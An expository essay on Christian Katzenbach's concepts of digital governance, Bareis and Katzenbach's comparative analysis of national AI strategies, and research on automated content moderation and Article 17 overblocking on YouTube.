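# Christian Katzenbach on AI imaginaries and the governance of AI

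## Katzenbach's career and his concepts of governance

Christian Katzenbach is a communication and technology scholar at the University of Bremen who studies how societies make rules for digital technology. He argues that these rules come partly from laws and regulators, and partly from unplanned habits, software that sorts and blocks, and shared ideas of what a technology will bring. Since about 2018 he has applied this view to artificial intelligence, most prominently in "Talking AI into Being", a paper he wrote with Jascha Bareis that compares four governments' AI strategies.

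Katzenbach studied media and communication, philosophy and computer science in Berlin, Madrid and Potsdam, according to *Christian Katzenbach, Prof. Dr*, his profile at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin. He helped build up the institute from 2011 and later headed its research programme on the evolving digital society. He took his doctorate at Freie Universität Berlin in 2016, and his thesis won the German Communication Association's dissertation prize, according to *Prof. Dr. Christian Katzenbach*, his profile at ZeMKI in Bremen. In 2017 he published *Die Regeln digitaler Kommunikation* (The Rules of Digital Communication), whose subtitle places governance between norm, discourse and technology. Since September 2021 he has held a chair at Bremen, where he leads a lab on platform governance.

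His theoretical work relies on argument, other people's research and a few short cases, and it presents no new data. Readers can check whether its concepts identify things that the older vocabulary misses and whether anyone could apply them to a new case, but the work can't be right or wrong in the way a measurement can.

### Governance as reflexive coordination

The internet is fairly orderly even though it has no government. Scholars usually call the source of that order "governance". Hofmann, Katzenbach and Gollatz pointed out in *Between coordination and regulation* (2017, first published online in 2016) that this word covers two incompatible ideas. Some researchers use it to mean deliberate steering, while others mean order that arises in many places at once with nobody in charge.

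Governance is broader than regulation, which Hofmann and colleagues define as a targeted intervention, public or private, that aims to influence how others behave. Much of what keeps the internet in order was never planned. Technical standards have effects their designers never considered, and users settle into conventions that no one laid down. A researcher who equates governance with regulation would look for somebody's purpose and ask whether the intervention achieved it, and so would overlook this unplanned order.

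Defining governance instead as coordination, meaning any way in which people adjust to one another, would be too broad. It would cover the unplanned part, but it would also cover people queuing for a bus, and if all of social life is governance, the word no longer distinguishes governance from anything else.

The complaint about coordination, that the term becomes useless, is hard to answer. The complaint that regulation leaves things out is easier to answer, because a defender could reply that unplanned order is real and important but needs some other name. To that extent the argument is about words, but the choice of word matters in practice because it determines where a researcher looks.

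Hofmann and colleagues define governance as "reflexive coordination", the coordinating that people do when ordinary coordination has become a problem. People usually coordinate by routine, without thinking about it. Sometimes their expectations collide, and they find that they have been judging the same situation by different standards. They then argue about what the situation is and have to justify what they used to do by habit. The routine may survive this, change, or give way to another. The approach draws on the economics of convention, a French school that studies the shared standards by which people judge and justify what they do.

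The early history of domain names illustrates the definition. In the early 1990s the first person to ask for a name got it, and this routine held because the few people involved expected nothing else. In 1994 the journalist Joshua Quittner registered mcdonalds.com while writing for the magazine *Wired* about companies that had not yet claimed their names. Over the next few years trademark owners began to object to registrations like that one. Registrars held that a name belonged to whoever registered it first, while trademark lawyers held that it belonged to whoever owned the mark. Their dispute reflected a deeper disagreement about whether a domain name was a technical address or something closer to a shop sign. In 1999 ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, adopted a policy under which a trademark owner can take a name from someone who registered it in bad faith.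 In Hofmann and colleagues' terms, everyday registration is coordination, the 1999 policy is regulation, and governance is the years of argument in which people worked out that a policy was needed and what it should protect.

On a literal reading, an observer could have spotted that critical moment at the time, because people need only start to redefine the situation, and complaints and lawsuits are visible once filed. But almost every quarrel on the internet would then qualify, so the concept would again seem too broad, though less so than before. A stricter reading would count only disputes that end up changing a routine, and nobody can know which those are until they are over. Quittner's registration could pass for a prank in 1994, and it looks significant now because of what ICANN did five years later.

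A researcher can reduce the problem by deciding on the signs in advance, such as the opening of a formal consultation or a change in a published rule. The Platform Governance Archive, built by Katzenbach's group, would help. HIIG describes it as a longitudinal corpus of platform policies. Changes to written rules are easy to date in such a collection, but it is much harder to find disputes that left the rules unchanged, or the grievances of people who never got a hearing. The second gap seems more serious, because the definition depends on conflicts becoming visible and some people are far better placed than others to make theirs visible.

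Michael Madison, a law professor, reviewed the article for Jotwell in December 2016. He accepts both rejections and welcomes the framework as new but recognisably continuous with earlier work, though he does not address the question of hindsight. He adds a comparison with the "recursive public", a term the anthropologist Christopher Kelty coined for open-source software communities, whose members argue over and rebuild the technical and legal means by which the community exists. Madison takes the likeness as evidence that reflexive coordination describes more than internet governance. The convergence is interesting because Kelty worked in a different tradition and for different purposes. But it is modest evidence, because people who write open-source software routinely dispute their own rules in public, which makes them about the easiest case for the theory.

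### Algorithmic governance

Software poses a problem for any account of governance that starts from people arguing, because a program can sort, rank or block without anyone discussing it. Katzenbach had worked on this problem since his chapters of 2012 and 2013, which treated technologies as institutions and took up the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's slogan "code is law", meaning that software constrains people much as statutes do. He set out this work most fully with Lena Ulbricht, a political scientist in Berlin, in *Algorithmic governance* (Katzenbach and Ulbricht, 2019). The article belongs to *Defining concepts of the digital society*, a HIIG series on the field's main terms that he edited with Thomas Christian Bächle for *Internet Policy Review*, a journal Katzenbach had helped to found.

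*Algorithmic governance* defines its subject as social ordering that works through algorithms, whether or not a state is behind it. The idea comes from both the technology industry and scholarship. According to *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017), the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly coined the term "algorithmic regulation" for data-driven governance. O'Reilly envisioned rules that adjust as new data come in, and listed the conditions under which this would succeed. Scholars were more suspicious. The references in *Algorithmic governance* include Francesca Musiani's "Governance by algorithms" (2013) and work on machine learning in public administration.

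Katzenbach and Ulbricht follow the concept through the public sector, the management of workers and the ordering of online communication, and find the same disputes in each:

- Surveillance. A system that ranks people needs records about them, so someone has to turn their conduct into data.
- Bias. Records carry the marks of earlier unfair treatment, and a system that learns from them can repeat it.
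- Agency. It is often unclear who decided: the program, the firm that built it or the official who followed its output.
- Transparency. The people a decision affects may have no means of finding out how it came about.

They keep so broad a term mainly because the same four complaints recur across systems, which brings together researchers who had been working separately. That is a fair reason, but the recurrence does not show that the systems work alike. A warehouse scheduling tool and a welfare fraud detector might raise the same complaints for quite different reasons.

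The article includes two short case studies, one on predictive policing and one on automated content moderation. In predictive policing, police forces use software to estimate from past records where crimes are likely or who is likely to commit them. Katzenbach and Ulbricht conclude from the two cases that algorithmic governance is "multiple, contingent and contested", meaning that it takes different forms in different places and that interests, power and resistance shape it.

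Other accounts of predictive policing partly support this. *From Predictive Policing to Legal Tech* (2019), published by the German lawyers' association RAV, reports that Chicago, London and Zurich were already using software aimed at future offenders. The German program PRECOBS, by contrast, forecasts where burglaries will happen. The police forces described in *Vor die Lage kommen*, Bertelsmann Stiftung's study of predictive policing in Germany, regarded such systems as an addition to their existing prevention methods, not a replacement. When the Max Planck Institute in Freiburg evaluated PRECOBS in 2017, it struggled to draw robust statistical conclusions about whether the program reduced crime.

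"Multiple" is therefore easy to support, and the disputes are enough to support "contested". "Contingent" is a stronger claim, because it means that things could have gone otherwise. Differences between countries suggest this but don't prove it, since each country's laws and police might have left it little choice. Two short case studies can illustrate the claim, but to establish it, someone would have to trace the decisions in one place and find the point where a different choice was possible.

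Ulbricht also co-wrote the best statement of the rival term, algorithmic regulation. *Algorithmic regulation* (Ulbricht and Yeung, 2021) builds on a 2017 definition by the legal scholar Karen Yeung. Algorithmic regulation is the intentional use of algorithmic decision-making to manage risk or change behaviour in pursuit of a goal fixed beforehand. Its three parts are setting a standard, gathering information about conduct, and intervening when conduct departs from the standard. The Uber app fits well because it measures what drivers do and steers them, and drivers who do not comply risk exclusion from the platform.

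Ulbricht and Yeung acknowledge that other systems fit badly. Two United Nations platforms, Haze Gazer and CycloMon, map air pollution and cyclones but neither make nor recommend decisions, so they fall outside Yeung's original definition. Yet researchers who studied them found that the way data were chosen and combined introduced norms and made it less clear who was responsible for what. In security work, the goal may be too vague or changeable to count as fixed beforehand. Katzenbach and Ulbricht's wider term covers all of these systems because it doesn't require a regulator with a purpose.

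The contrast is not sharp, because Ulbricht and Yeung treat regulation as a part of governance and find "no clear-cut difference" between the two terms in scholarly use. They suspect that the choice often reflects an author's discipline. They also have a substantive reason for preferring "regulation". Talk of governance developed around states that had moved from "rowing" (providing services) to "steering" (directing others who provide them). Many algorithmic systems are closer to rowing, since whoever runs them imposes rules on people who had no part in negotiating them. The word "governance" can hide this because it suggests dispersed, cooperative ordering.

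### Sociotechnical imaginaries

Routines and software don't explain why people want a technology, so Katzenbach also draws on science and technology studies, which examines how science and society shape each other. In *Containing the Atom*, Jasanoff and Kim (2009) introduced the "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared, publicly expressed vision of a desirable future that a technology is expected to bring about. They thought their field had paid too little attention to how people outside science promote and receive it, and so had little theory of how technology relates to political power.

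Jasanoff and Kim compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might get out of control, and its guiding idea was "containment". South Korea's was "atoms for development", and the state took up nuclear technology as part of building the nation. They argue that these visions underlay very different responses to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to the anti-nuclear movement. Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne write in *Shaping the future*, their review of the concept, that shared visions shape technology and that the resulting technology also shapes what a society goes on to imagine.

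The comparison is well designed because both countries faced the same shocks, but it cannot isolate the effect of the imaginary. South Korea was under authoritarian rule for most of the period between the two accidents, and that alone could explain much of how the state responded to protest.

Mager and Katzenbach (2021) apply the concept to digital technology in *Future imaginaries in the making and governing of digital technology*, the introduction to a special issue of *New Media & Society* that they edited. Astrid Mager is a Vienna-based scholar of science and technology studies. They agree that an imaginary is held by many people and stabilized by institutions, but they reject the idea of a single national vision that the state carries out. They argue that digital imaginaries are multiple and contested, since several circulate at once and groups fight over which should prevail. These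 imaginaries are also commodified, because technology companies produce visions of the future as part of their business and use them to sell products. Mager and Katzenbach conclude that companies increasingly dominate the production of these visions and take over some of the power to govern the future that public institutions used to have.

This suits digital technology better than a model drawn from state nuclear programmes, but it makes the concept harder to apply. An imaginary must be collectively held and stable, but it may also be one of several that rivals dispute, and the definition does not specify when a company's sales pitch becomes one. The obvious sign is adoption by institutions, as when a vision appears in budgets, school curricula and procurement rules.

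### How the concepts fit together

Most of what these concepts describe is not found in statutes. In the German police example, no law specifies which street a patrol car drives down on a given night. Patrols follow habit, and forecasts redirect some of them. The forces adopted forecasting partly because they expected it to put them a step ahead of offenders, which is roughly what the German title of the Bertelsmann Stiftung study means. When lawyers or residents object to the forecasts and the police have to defend or change what they do, that is governance as Hofmann and colleagues define it.

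Katzenbach's two uses of "governance" still do not fit together perfectly. In the 2016 article, governance happens when a routine breaks down, whereas algorithmic governance is most effective when nothing breaks down, a program sorts thousands of cases a day and no one complains. The most workable reading is probably to treat algorithms as one source of order and reflexive coordination as the way people remake that order when it stops satisfying them, though this gives up the strict 2016 definition. Imaginaries matter to both, since they help to explain why an institution installs a system and supply much of what people appeal to when they later disagree about it.

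## What four governments' AI strategies say

Governments began publishing national AI strategies in 2016, combining a vision for the technology with funding, rules or planned measures. These strategies are a good place to look for imaginaries because a government can put money and law behind the future it describes. In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) compared the strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. They found that the four governments give similar accounts of why AI matters but hope it will lead to very different societies. They also argue that describing these futures helps bring them about, a claim that is much harder to show from documents.

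Jascha Bareis, a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, wrote in his doctoral dissertation, *National Tech Rhetoric in a Global AI Race* (2025), that he did about 75 per cent of the work on the paper, including all of the analysis.

### Fourteen documents

The sample has five American documents and three each from Germany, France and China. Bareis and Katzenbach chose documents that a government in office between 2016 and 2020 had officially published as an AI strategy and that contained some policy measures. They added one American text from June 2021 because the Biden administration had just taken over. The collection is mixed and includes a plan from China's State Council, a speech by Emmanuel Macron, two Pentagon strategy summaries and the German government's comments on an EU white paper.

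They first read everything closely, regardless of country, and noted the recurring themes. They then grouped the themes into a few building blocks, worked out how the blocks fit together as a story, and compared the futures the story led to in each country. They support each theme with quotations but give no counts, so a reader can check that a passage exists but can't easily tell how typical it is.

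The fourteen documents include none of the three AI reports that the Obama administration published in the last months of 2016, although their dates seem to make them eligible. In their 2018 article *Global AI race*, Bareis and Katzenbach had described those reports as thorough and noted that they dealt with fairness, safety and international cooperation. Four of the five American documents in the later study come from Donald Trump's first administration, so the American vision of AI it presents is mostly that administration's.

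Bareis and Katzenbach read the documents using three older ideas. The first comes from the communication scholar Vincent Mosco, who wrote that myths are "neither true nor false, but living or dead". A myth in this sense is a story that people act on, and the scholar's job is to learn why they find it so compelling. Mosco also thought that myths depoliticize a subject by leaving out its history and the people who made the decisions.

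The "technological sublime", a term from the historians Leo Marx and David Nye, describes awe at technology. The Romantics felt awe at mountains and storms, and in the nineteenth century people began to feel it at railways. This awe leads people to celebrate progress and overlook its problems. The last idea, the sociology of expectations, is that promises about a new technology attract money and allies, and people who have committed themselves then treat those promises as requirements. Such promises are called performative because they help produce what they describe.

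### The shared story

All four governments begin by presenting AI as unavoidable. Sometimes they describe it as a break with everything that came before, as when China's State Council wrote in 2017 that AI "will profoundly change human society and life". At other times they place it in a line of earlier triumphs, as when Michael Kratsios, a technology adviser in Trump's White House, set it beside American oil and American medicine. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that both uses of history make AI look like a force that arrives by itself and that people can only adapt to.

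The governments then cite competition to argue that AI is necessary as well as unavoidable. Germany's High-Tech Strategy warned that in this phase of digitalisation "the fast beat the slow". The argument links technology to economic performance, and economic performance to a society's cohesion and ability to defend itself. The Pentagon made all these links when it warned that failing to adopt AI would weaken alliances, close markets and lower the standard of living. This argument makes anyone who doubts the value of AI seem to doubt national security as well.

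The story ends with an uncertain future in which AI might bring prosperity or mass unemployment, so the country needs leaders to steer it. Macron put this most personally, promising a European renaissance and telling his audience "you can count on me".

Bareis and Katzenbach notice that this ending clashes with the beginning, since a historical force that sweeps over society seems to leave little for a president to decide. They call the shift "somewhat inconsistent" and explain it by its usefulness to politicians, who can make AI seem urgent by presenting it as inevitable and still have room to act if its outcome is uncertain.

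The inconsistency may be milder than they suggest, because a government can believe both that AI will arrive regardless of policy and that its effects depend on policy. But presenting AI as inevitable removes the option of keeping it out of some part of life, since nobody debates whether to have something that is coming anyway. That seems to be the more important finding, and it holds even if the two beliefs are consistent.

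The Chinese plan also fits the last step less well than the other three do. Bareis and Katzenbach say that all the strategies present the future as undetermined, but in their 2018 article they wrote that China "does not formulate ambitions" and simply declares where it will stand by a given year. A government can claim leadership by setting a timetable as well as by stressing that the future is uncertain.

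A later study supports much of the shared story. In *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026) analysed 22 strategies from the European Economic Area. They found that the strategies contrast fear with hope to create urgency and call for leadership, which is close to the ending that Bareis and Katzenbach describe. They also observed three committees drafting AI strategies over six months and interviewed three people. They conclude that the drafters shaped these appeals deliberately, with the wider public as well as other officials in mind. Bareis and Katzenbach could not have known this because they had only finished texts. However, the two studies are not fully independent, as the same Norwegian research grant supported both and the later one builds on the earlier.

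### Four different futures

The German government tied AI to manufacturing, under the slogan "AI made in Germany", and to ethical aims such as participation and self-determination. Bareis and Katzenbach find these aims vague but recognise the language of the German constitution in them.

France's vision of AI was humanist, with the state in charge. In his speech, Macron invoked Descartes and Prometheus and spoke of a moral responsibility to keep technology an instrument of freedom. He drew on a report in which Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, recommended that France concentrate on health, transport, the environment, and defence and security. Macron promised €1.5 billion over his term, most of it for research and industrial projects.

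Trump's White House described AI as a tool for American workers and industry, and promised to remove barriers to innovation "wherever and whenever we can". It still intervened when jobs were at stake. The 2018 article mentions $200 million in federal grants for technical education, matched by $300 million from private industry, and describes the funding as slightly at odds with the talk of deregulation.

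In the Chinese plan, the State Council expected AI to detect changes in the mood of groups, give early warning of security threats and help maintain "social stability". It also hoped AI would ease the strains of an ageing population and a damaged environment. Bareis and Katzenbach treat this as a technological fix, a technical product offered as the solution to a social problem. The Chinese documents were by far the most specific. The State Council aimed for an AI market worth about €130 billion by 2030, and a follow-up plan specified how precisely a consumer drone should stabilise its camera by 2020.

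Bareis and Katzenbach attribute these contrasts to the "vast cultural, political, and economic differences" between the countries. That is plausible, but some of the contrast could come from the kinds of documents compared. A president speaking at the Collège de France is likely to mention Descartes, and officials who host a summit for industry are likely to praise free markets. A state planning document will contain targets in almost any country. Comparing documents of the same kind, such as ministry plans with budgets attached, would show how much of the difference remains.

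The findings also depend on the researcher's question. Paltieli studied the AI strategies of several democracies as political texts and found a vision in which AI helps democracy out of its difficulties. In that vision, citizens control their own data but are expected to share it for the common good. This common thread differs from the one the four-country study found in the same kind of document, but doesn't contradict it.

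### From vision to lock-in

In its most ambitious part, *Talking AI into Being* argues that the strategies help bring about the visions they describe. A government first announces a vision, then funds research and business, sets principles and writes rules, so that the vision begins to take shape in projects and organisations. These create path dependency, meaning that each commitment makes the next one in the same direction easier. This may end in lock-in, when leaving the path has become very hard. Politicians also find it hard to change course, because they have promised results in public and lose face if none arrive.

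Bareis and Katzenbach write in the abstract that the strategies "yield a performative lock-in function". Their claim is weaker in the body of the paper, where path dependency "might even lead to lock-in effects down the road" and resistance, patent disputes or the fall of a government can interrupt the process. The evidence supports only the weaker version, because the study doesn't follow any policy to its result and, by their own account, does not primarily analyse funding or regulation. To measure lock-in, a researcher would have to find a government that wanted to leave its chosen path and show that earlier commitments made this too difficult.

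In earlier work, however, they compared the Villani report with Macron's speech and found a "striking" gap between the report's many proposals and Macron's few commitments. Macron took up two of the report's four sectors and left out its plan for a public laboratory to study how AI changes work. Evidently the government could easily drop parts of the vision at that stage. This is weak evidence against lock-in, which is supposed to happen only after the money has been spent, but it shows that a vision in an official report doesn't bind anyone by itself.

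Katzenbach told the researcher Nicolas Nova in 2019 that the effect of the strategies' framings on policy was "hard to evaluate for now". The interview, *I miss imaginaries that spell out ideas of AI* (Nova, 2019), was for a report commissioned by the City of Lyon. Katzenbach thought that the strategies probably reflected ideas already circulating in each country. If so, a strategy could be more a result of a country's direction than a cause of it. He also said that policies usually fall short without broad public support, and gave the example of Europe's smoking bans, which he thought worked because people had already become more interested in their health.

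### Two strategies from 2025

If the patterns Bareis and Katzenbach described in their 2021 analysis are durable, later strategies should contain a similar story, and the national visions should still be recognisable. The comparison below, which is not theirs, applies their scheme to one American and one Chinese strategy from 2025.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) fits the scheme closely. In its opening statement, Trump speaks of a new frontier of discovery that could change the global balance of power, and calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. In the introduction, officials also appeal to past triumphs, saying in a passage quoted by The Hill that the country must win this race "just like we won the space race". The vision is still patriotic and centred on American innovation, but the goal is now dominance,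 where earlier it was to remain the "global leader". The government's web page on the plan, *AI Action Plan*, lists accompanying executive orders from July 2025 to speed up permits for data centres and promote exports of American AI technology.

China's strategy fits this pattern less well. In August 2025, the *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025) called for AI in almost every part of the economy and society. The State Council presents AI as a historic break as strongly as before, writing that it is to "reshape humanity's paradigms of production and living". Its concern with order is also as strong as before, and it again wants AI used for early warning in public security. It expects AI agents and smart devices to reach a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. The United States Studies Centre reads the policy as a continuation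 of the 2017 roadmap.

In 2025, however, the State Council put much less emphasis on rivalry than in its 2017 plan, which had called AI a new focus of international competition. It now called AI "an international public good", promised help to poorer countries and supported a leading role for the United Nations. This may be partly because the 2025 document is a directive on adopting AI at home, which gave the State Council less reason to invoke a foreign rival. Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach (2026), in *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, examined a wider set of government documents and still expect the race between the United States and China to intensify. They describe the European Union as more of a bystander that hopes to lead on norms and standards.

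The story and the national visions have thus lasted fairly well, though one of the two documents leaves out the competition step. This is little evidence for or against lock-in, because neither country offers a case of new leaders who tried to turn back. Trump was president in both 2018 and 2025, and the same party has governed China throughout. The Biden administration's 2021 text is a slightly better test because it followed a change of party, and it also linked prosperity to technological leadership. But AI improved enormously over these years, which would give any government a reason to continue whether or not it felt bound by old promises.

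### Whether AI was "severely hyped"

At the end of *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach write that recent advances in AI "are severely hyped" and that governments add to the hype when they should act as watchdogs and soberly assess the risks and potentials. Katzenbach had been more specific in the 2019 interview, describing a myth of human intelligence and empathy that AI was "simply not able to deliver".

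Later events weigh heavily against this, at least where intelligence is concerned. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, confirmed the result with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In 2024, Bareis still cited ChatGPT's failures at simple counting as a sign that language models were not equipped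 for exact algebra. The officials who wrote in 2017 and 2018 that AI would transform science now look closer to the truth than the scholars who thought they were carried away.

Mosco offers the available defence of the narrative analysis. If a myth is living or dead and never true or false, a scholar can study what a story about AI does without deciding whether it will come true. The White House and the State Council did tell the stories that Bareis and Katzenbach describe, and those stories left little room to ask where a society might prefer to do without AI. But this defence does not cover the judgement about hype, which is a claim about what AI could do. The study never examined the technology, so it had no evidence of its own for that claim.

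Bareis has since changed the definition of hype. His dissertation borrows from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished liars from people who don't care whether what they say is true. Bareis defines hype as this indifference to truth, and he calls governments "performative AI hypers". A hyped statement can therefore be correct. But calling a statement hype is now a claim about what the speaker cared about, and a strategy document is poor evidence for that. Observation of the people who draft strategies, of the kind Bucher and colleagues carried out, would be better.

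Part of the original judgement may still stand. Governments also promised that AI would help with ageing populations, polluted cities and insecure jobs, and a proof in number theory is irrelevant to whether it did. Someone would have to check each promise against what happened.

Liberal Currents' *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, an essay by critics of the AI industry, objects to the word "hype" for a different reason. It defines hype as a promise that a tool can do something it can't, and argues that the word makes a political problem look like a technical one. For example, the US State Department uses AI to find visa holders whose speech it dislikes. The system will flag the wrong people, but if the aim is to frighten people into silence, its mistakes help, because nobody can be sure of being safe. Similarly, an employer who can plausibly threaten to replace workers with AI can pay them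 less, even if the AI does the job badly.

Much of *Talking AI into Being* is unaffected by this objection, because its main complaint is that stories of inevitability hide power and human choice. Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat reached a similar conclusion in *Creating certainty where there is none*, which examined 31 texts by technology commentators and their critics and found that assumptions in them about the pace of AI reduced the room for democratic decisions. The objection does apply to the closing advice of *Talking AI into Being*. A government could assess AI as soberly as Bareis and Katzenbach wish and then use an accurate system to suppress speech. A study of official visions also does not show who gained or lost when governments acted on them.

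### Katzenbach on AI as a public good

In the Nova interview, Katzenbach also complained that most concrete scenarios were about what was possible, convenient or efficient. He wanted visions that spelled out how AI could serve the public good, and especially scenarios without AI, in which a society identifies areas where it doesn't want automatic sorting and decision-making. Macron's strategy already used the phrase "public good", and the Chinese government has since adopted it for sharing AI with other countries. But it also aims for a penetration rate above 90 per cent, which hardly fits with keeping some areas free of AI.

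He returned to inevitability in a lecture in Berlin on 2 July 2026. The Weizenbaum Institute's announcement, *The Long and Quick Formation of Generative AI as Inevitable* (2026), begins with the claim that generative AI "did not simply arrive". Using the United States, China and Germany as examples, Katzenbach argued that governments, companies and other groups promote similar stories of disruption, competition and progress while pursuing different interests. This argument holds however capable AI is, because someone still has to decide whether a school or a police force will use it. He also discussed how disputes over copyright, creative work and mental health affect what generative AI becomes.

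## Automated content moderation and the promise that AI will fix it

Social media companies have used automated systems for years to decide which posts stay up, so their promises about AI are easier to compare with results than national strategies, which describe what AI might do one day. In *Algorithmic content moderation*, Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach (2020) explained how these systems worked and argued that even good ones could make some problems worse. They relied on press releases, technical reports and journalism because the companies disclosed so little, and they expected to have missed some systems.

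They study what they call algorithmic moderation, a kind of algorithmic governance in which systems classify users' content by matching or prediction and act on the result, for example by removing a post or closing an account.

### Matching and prediction

A matching system looks for copies of material that people have already identified as forbidden. It turns each file into a hash, a short string of data that serves as a fingerprint, and compares it with the hashes of banned files. Comparing hashes takes much less computation than comparing whole videos.

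Software makers use cryptographic hashes to show that nobody has tampered with a download. These hashes can't identify edited copies of a file, because any alteration, even to the colour of one pixel, produces a completely different hash. Perceptual hashes instead record features that people would notice, such as corners in an image or the frequencies in a song, so similar files get similar hashes. But someone could craft an image that looks like banned content and has the same hash as a harmless image, such as the Coca-Cola logo. If a company added the crafted image to its list of banned images, its system would start flagging the logo.

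Prediction is used to moderate content that nobody has seen before. People label many examples as, say, offensive or inoffensive. A program called a classifier then finds statistical patterns that separate the two groups and uses them to score new posts.

Gorwa and colleagues combine this distinction with a second one, between hard consequences (blocking or removal) and soft ones (flagging a post or making it less visible):

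| | Matching | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard** | PhotoDNA, Microsoft's system for finding known images of child abuse | Perspective API, a Google tool that scores comments for toxicity |
| **Soft** | Content ID, YouTube's copyright system | Twitter's quality filter, which hides probable spam and low-quality posts |

The placements of Content ID and Perspective are debatable. Copyright holders can use Content ID to take a video down as well as to collect its advertising revenue, and Perspective only returns a score, which a website might use just to warn the commenter. Gorwa and colleagues acknowledge that many of the systems can work either way. The columns describe the technology and the rows describe what a company chooses to do with it, so what a user loses depends on that choice as well as on the software.

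### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019, a gunman who murdered more than 50 people in Christchurch, New Zealand, broadcast the attack live on Facebook. The company's classifiers did not detect it. Rosen (2019) explained in Facebook's *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* that a classifier needs thousands of examples and that such footage is rare. The footage can also look like a livestreamed video game.

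Matching worked better once Facebook had a copy of the attack video. Sonderby (2019), in *Update on New Zealand*, reported that the company removed about 1.5 million videos of the attack in the first 24 hours and blocked more than 1.2 million of them, about 80 per cent, at upload. Facebook removed the other 300,000 or so after they had appeared. Many people had edited the video or filmed it from a screen, and Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions.

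Gorwa and colleagues give 1.5 million as the number of uploads, but Sonderby was counting removals. Both figures leave out copies that Facebook never found, so the filter stopped at most about 80 per cent of uploads and perhaps much less.

The figures also can't show wrongful removals, because every blocked video counts as a success. Facebook banned the footage even in news reports and in posts meant to raise awareness, so the total counts a journalist's clip the same way as a supporter's tribute. Outsiders would need a sample of the removed posts to find the errors. According to EFF, a digital rights group, leaked documents from Facebook's parent company Meta showed that its algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 per cent of the time.

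### Three risks

The first risk Gorwa and colleagues identify is that automation makes an already secretive process harder to understand. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Microsoft share a database of hashes of terrorist content. In 2016 Facebook said that matches would not lead to automatic removal, but after the Christchurch attack it emerged that the company had automatically blocked hundreds of thousands of uploads. Outsiders could not inspect the database or find out whether each company checked the hashes others added.

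Automation also complicates questions of fairness. Users found that Perspective rated the single word "Arabs" 63 per cent toxic and "I love führer" only 3 per cent. Engineers can correct mistakes like these, but they still have to choose a definition of offence. Some groups, for example, reclaim slurs by using them among themselves, and a rule against those words will affect these groups most, even if a classifier applies it perfectly.

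The last risk is that automation hides the political decisions in moderation. Facebook boasted of removing 99.6 per cent of terrorist propaganda proactively, but it reported takedown numbers only for ISIS and al-Qaeda. Who else counts as a terrorist is a political question, and a high percentage makes it look settled. Gorwa and colleagues compare this with spam filters, which work so smoothly that few people ask who decides what counts as spam.

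They consider matching less likely than prediction to cause incorrect removals, since people choose what goes on the list. This argument is strongest for images of child abuse, which are banned in any context. It is weaker for copyright, because Content ID can recognise a song in a parody without determining whether the parody is lawful.

### The turn to AI

At US congressional hearings in 2018, lawmakers pressed Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about misinformation, hate speech and privacy. Katzenbach (2019) writes in *Busted* that Zuckerberg replied more than a dozen times with phrases such as "AI will fix this". Katzenbach objected that people disagree about where free expression should end, so there is no single right answer for software to find.

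Katzenbach (2021) developed the point in *AI will fix this*, an introduction to a journal's special theme, arguing that the turn to AI was technical, discursive and political at once. The technical turn is the familiar story that machine learning improved and companies deployed it. In the discursive turn, people increasingly spoke of platforms as responsible for what users post. AI gave companies a way to accept that responsibility at scale, and it appealed to the same faith in a technological fix found in the national strategies. The political turn was toward stricter liability rules, which give platforms a reason to screen everything automatically. Katzenbach argued that the spread of AI depended on the discursive and political turns at least as much as on technical progress.

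The history in the 2020 paper fits this. YouTube began experimenting with content matching in 2006, as pressure from copyright owners grew, and the media company Viacom sued it soon afterwards. In 2016 the four companies behind the terrorism database promised the European Commission to take down hateful speech within 24 hours. But this sequence doesn't show how much each cause contributed, and none of these systems would exist if the software hadn't worked at all.

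### YouTube under Article 17

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive is a liability rule of this kind. A platform is liable for users' infringing uploads unless it has tried to get permission, made its best efforts to keep out works that owners have identified, and acted quickly on complaints. Critics feared it would force platforms to filter and block too much. Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023), in *Mandate to overblock?*, looked for early signs of this by comparing Germany, which applied the rule first, with France.

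In 2022, Dergacheva and Katzenbach checked a sample of 83,676 YouTube videos from a collection that other researchers had made in 2019, and found that 6,311, or 7.54 per cent, had disappeared. YouTube attributed only eight of these to a copyright complaint. However, when YouTube closes a channel after three copyright violations, it labels the videos as belonging to a deleted account, and when users remove a video themselves after a claim, the reason appears as unknown. Dergacheva and Katzenbach therefore also counted videos with these two labels if they belonged to genres prone to copyright claims, such as music and film. This raised their estimate of copyright-related removals to 1,819 videos, or 2.17 per cent of the sample.

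They also measured how evenly YouTube channels were spread across genres, using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each genre's percentage share. A higher number means less diversity, up to a maximum of 10,000 if every channel belongs to one genre.

| | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|
| Article 17 in force | 1 August 2021 | 24 November 2021 |
| Missing videos, without those made private | 1,681 | 1,855 |
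| Share probably related to copyright | 64.19% | 39.62% |
| Genre concentration, 2019 | 958 | 972 |
| Genre concentration, 2022 | 1,225 | 1,055 |

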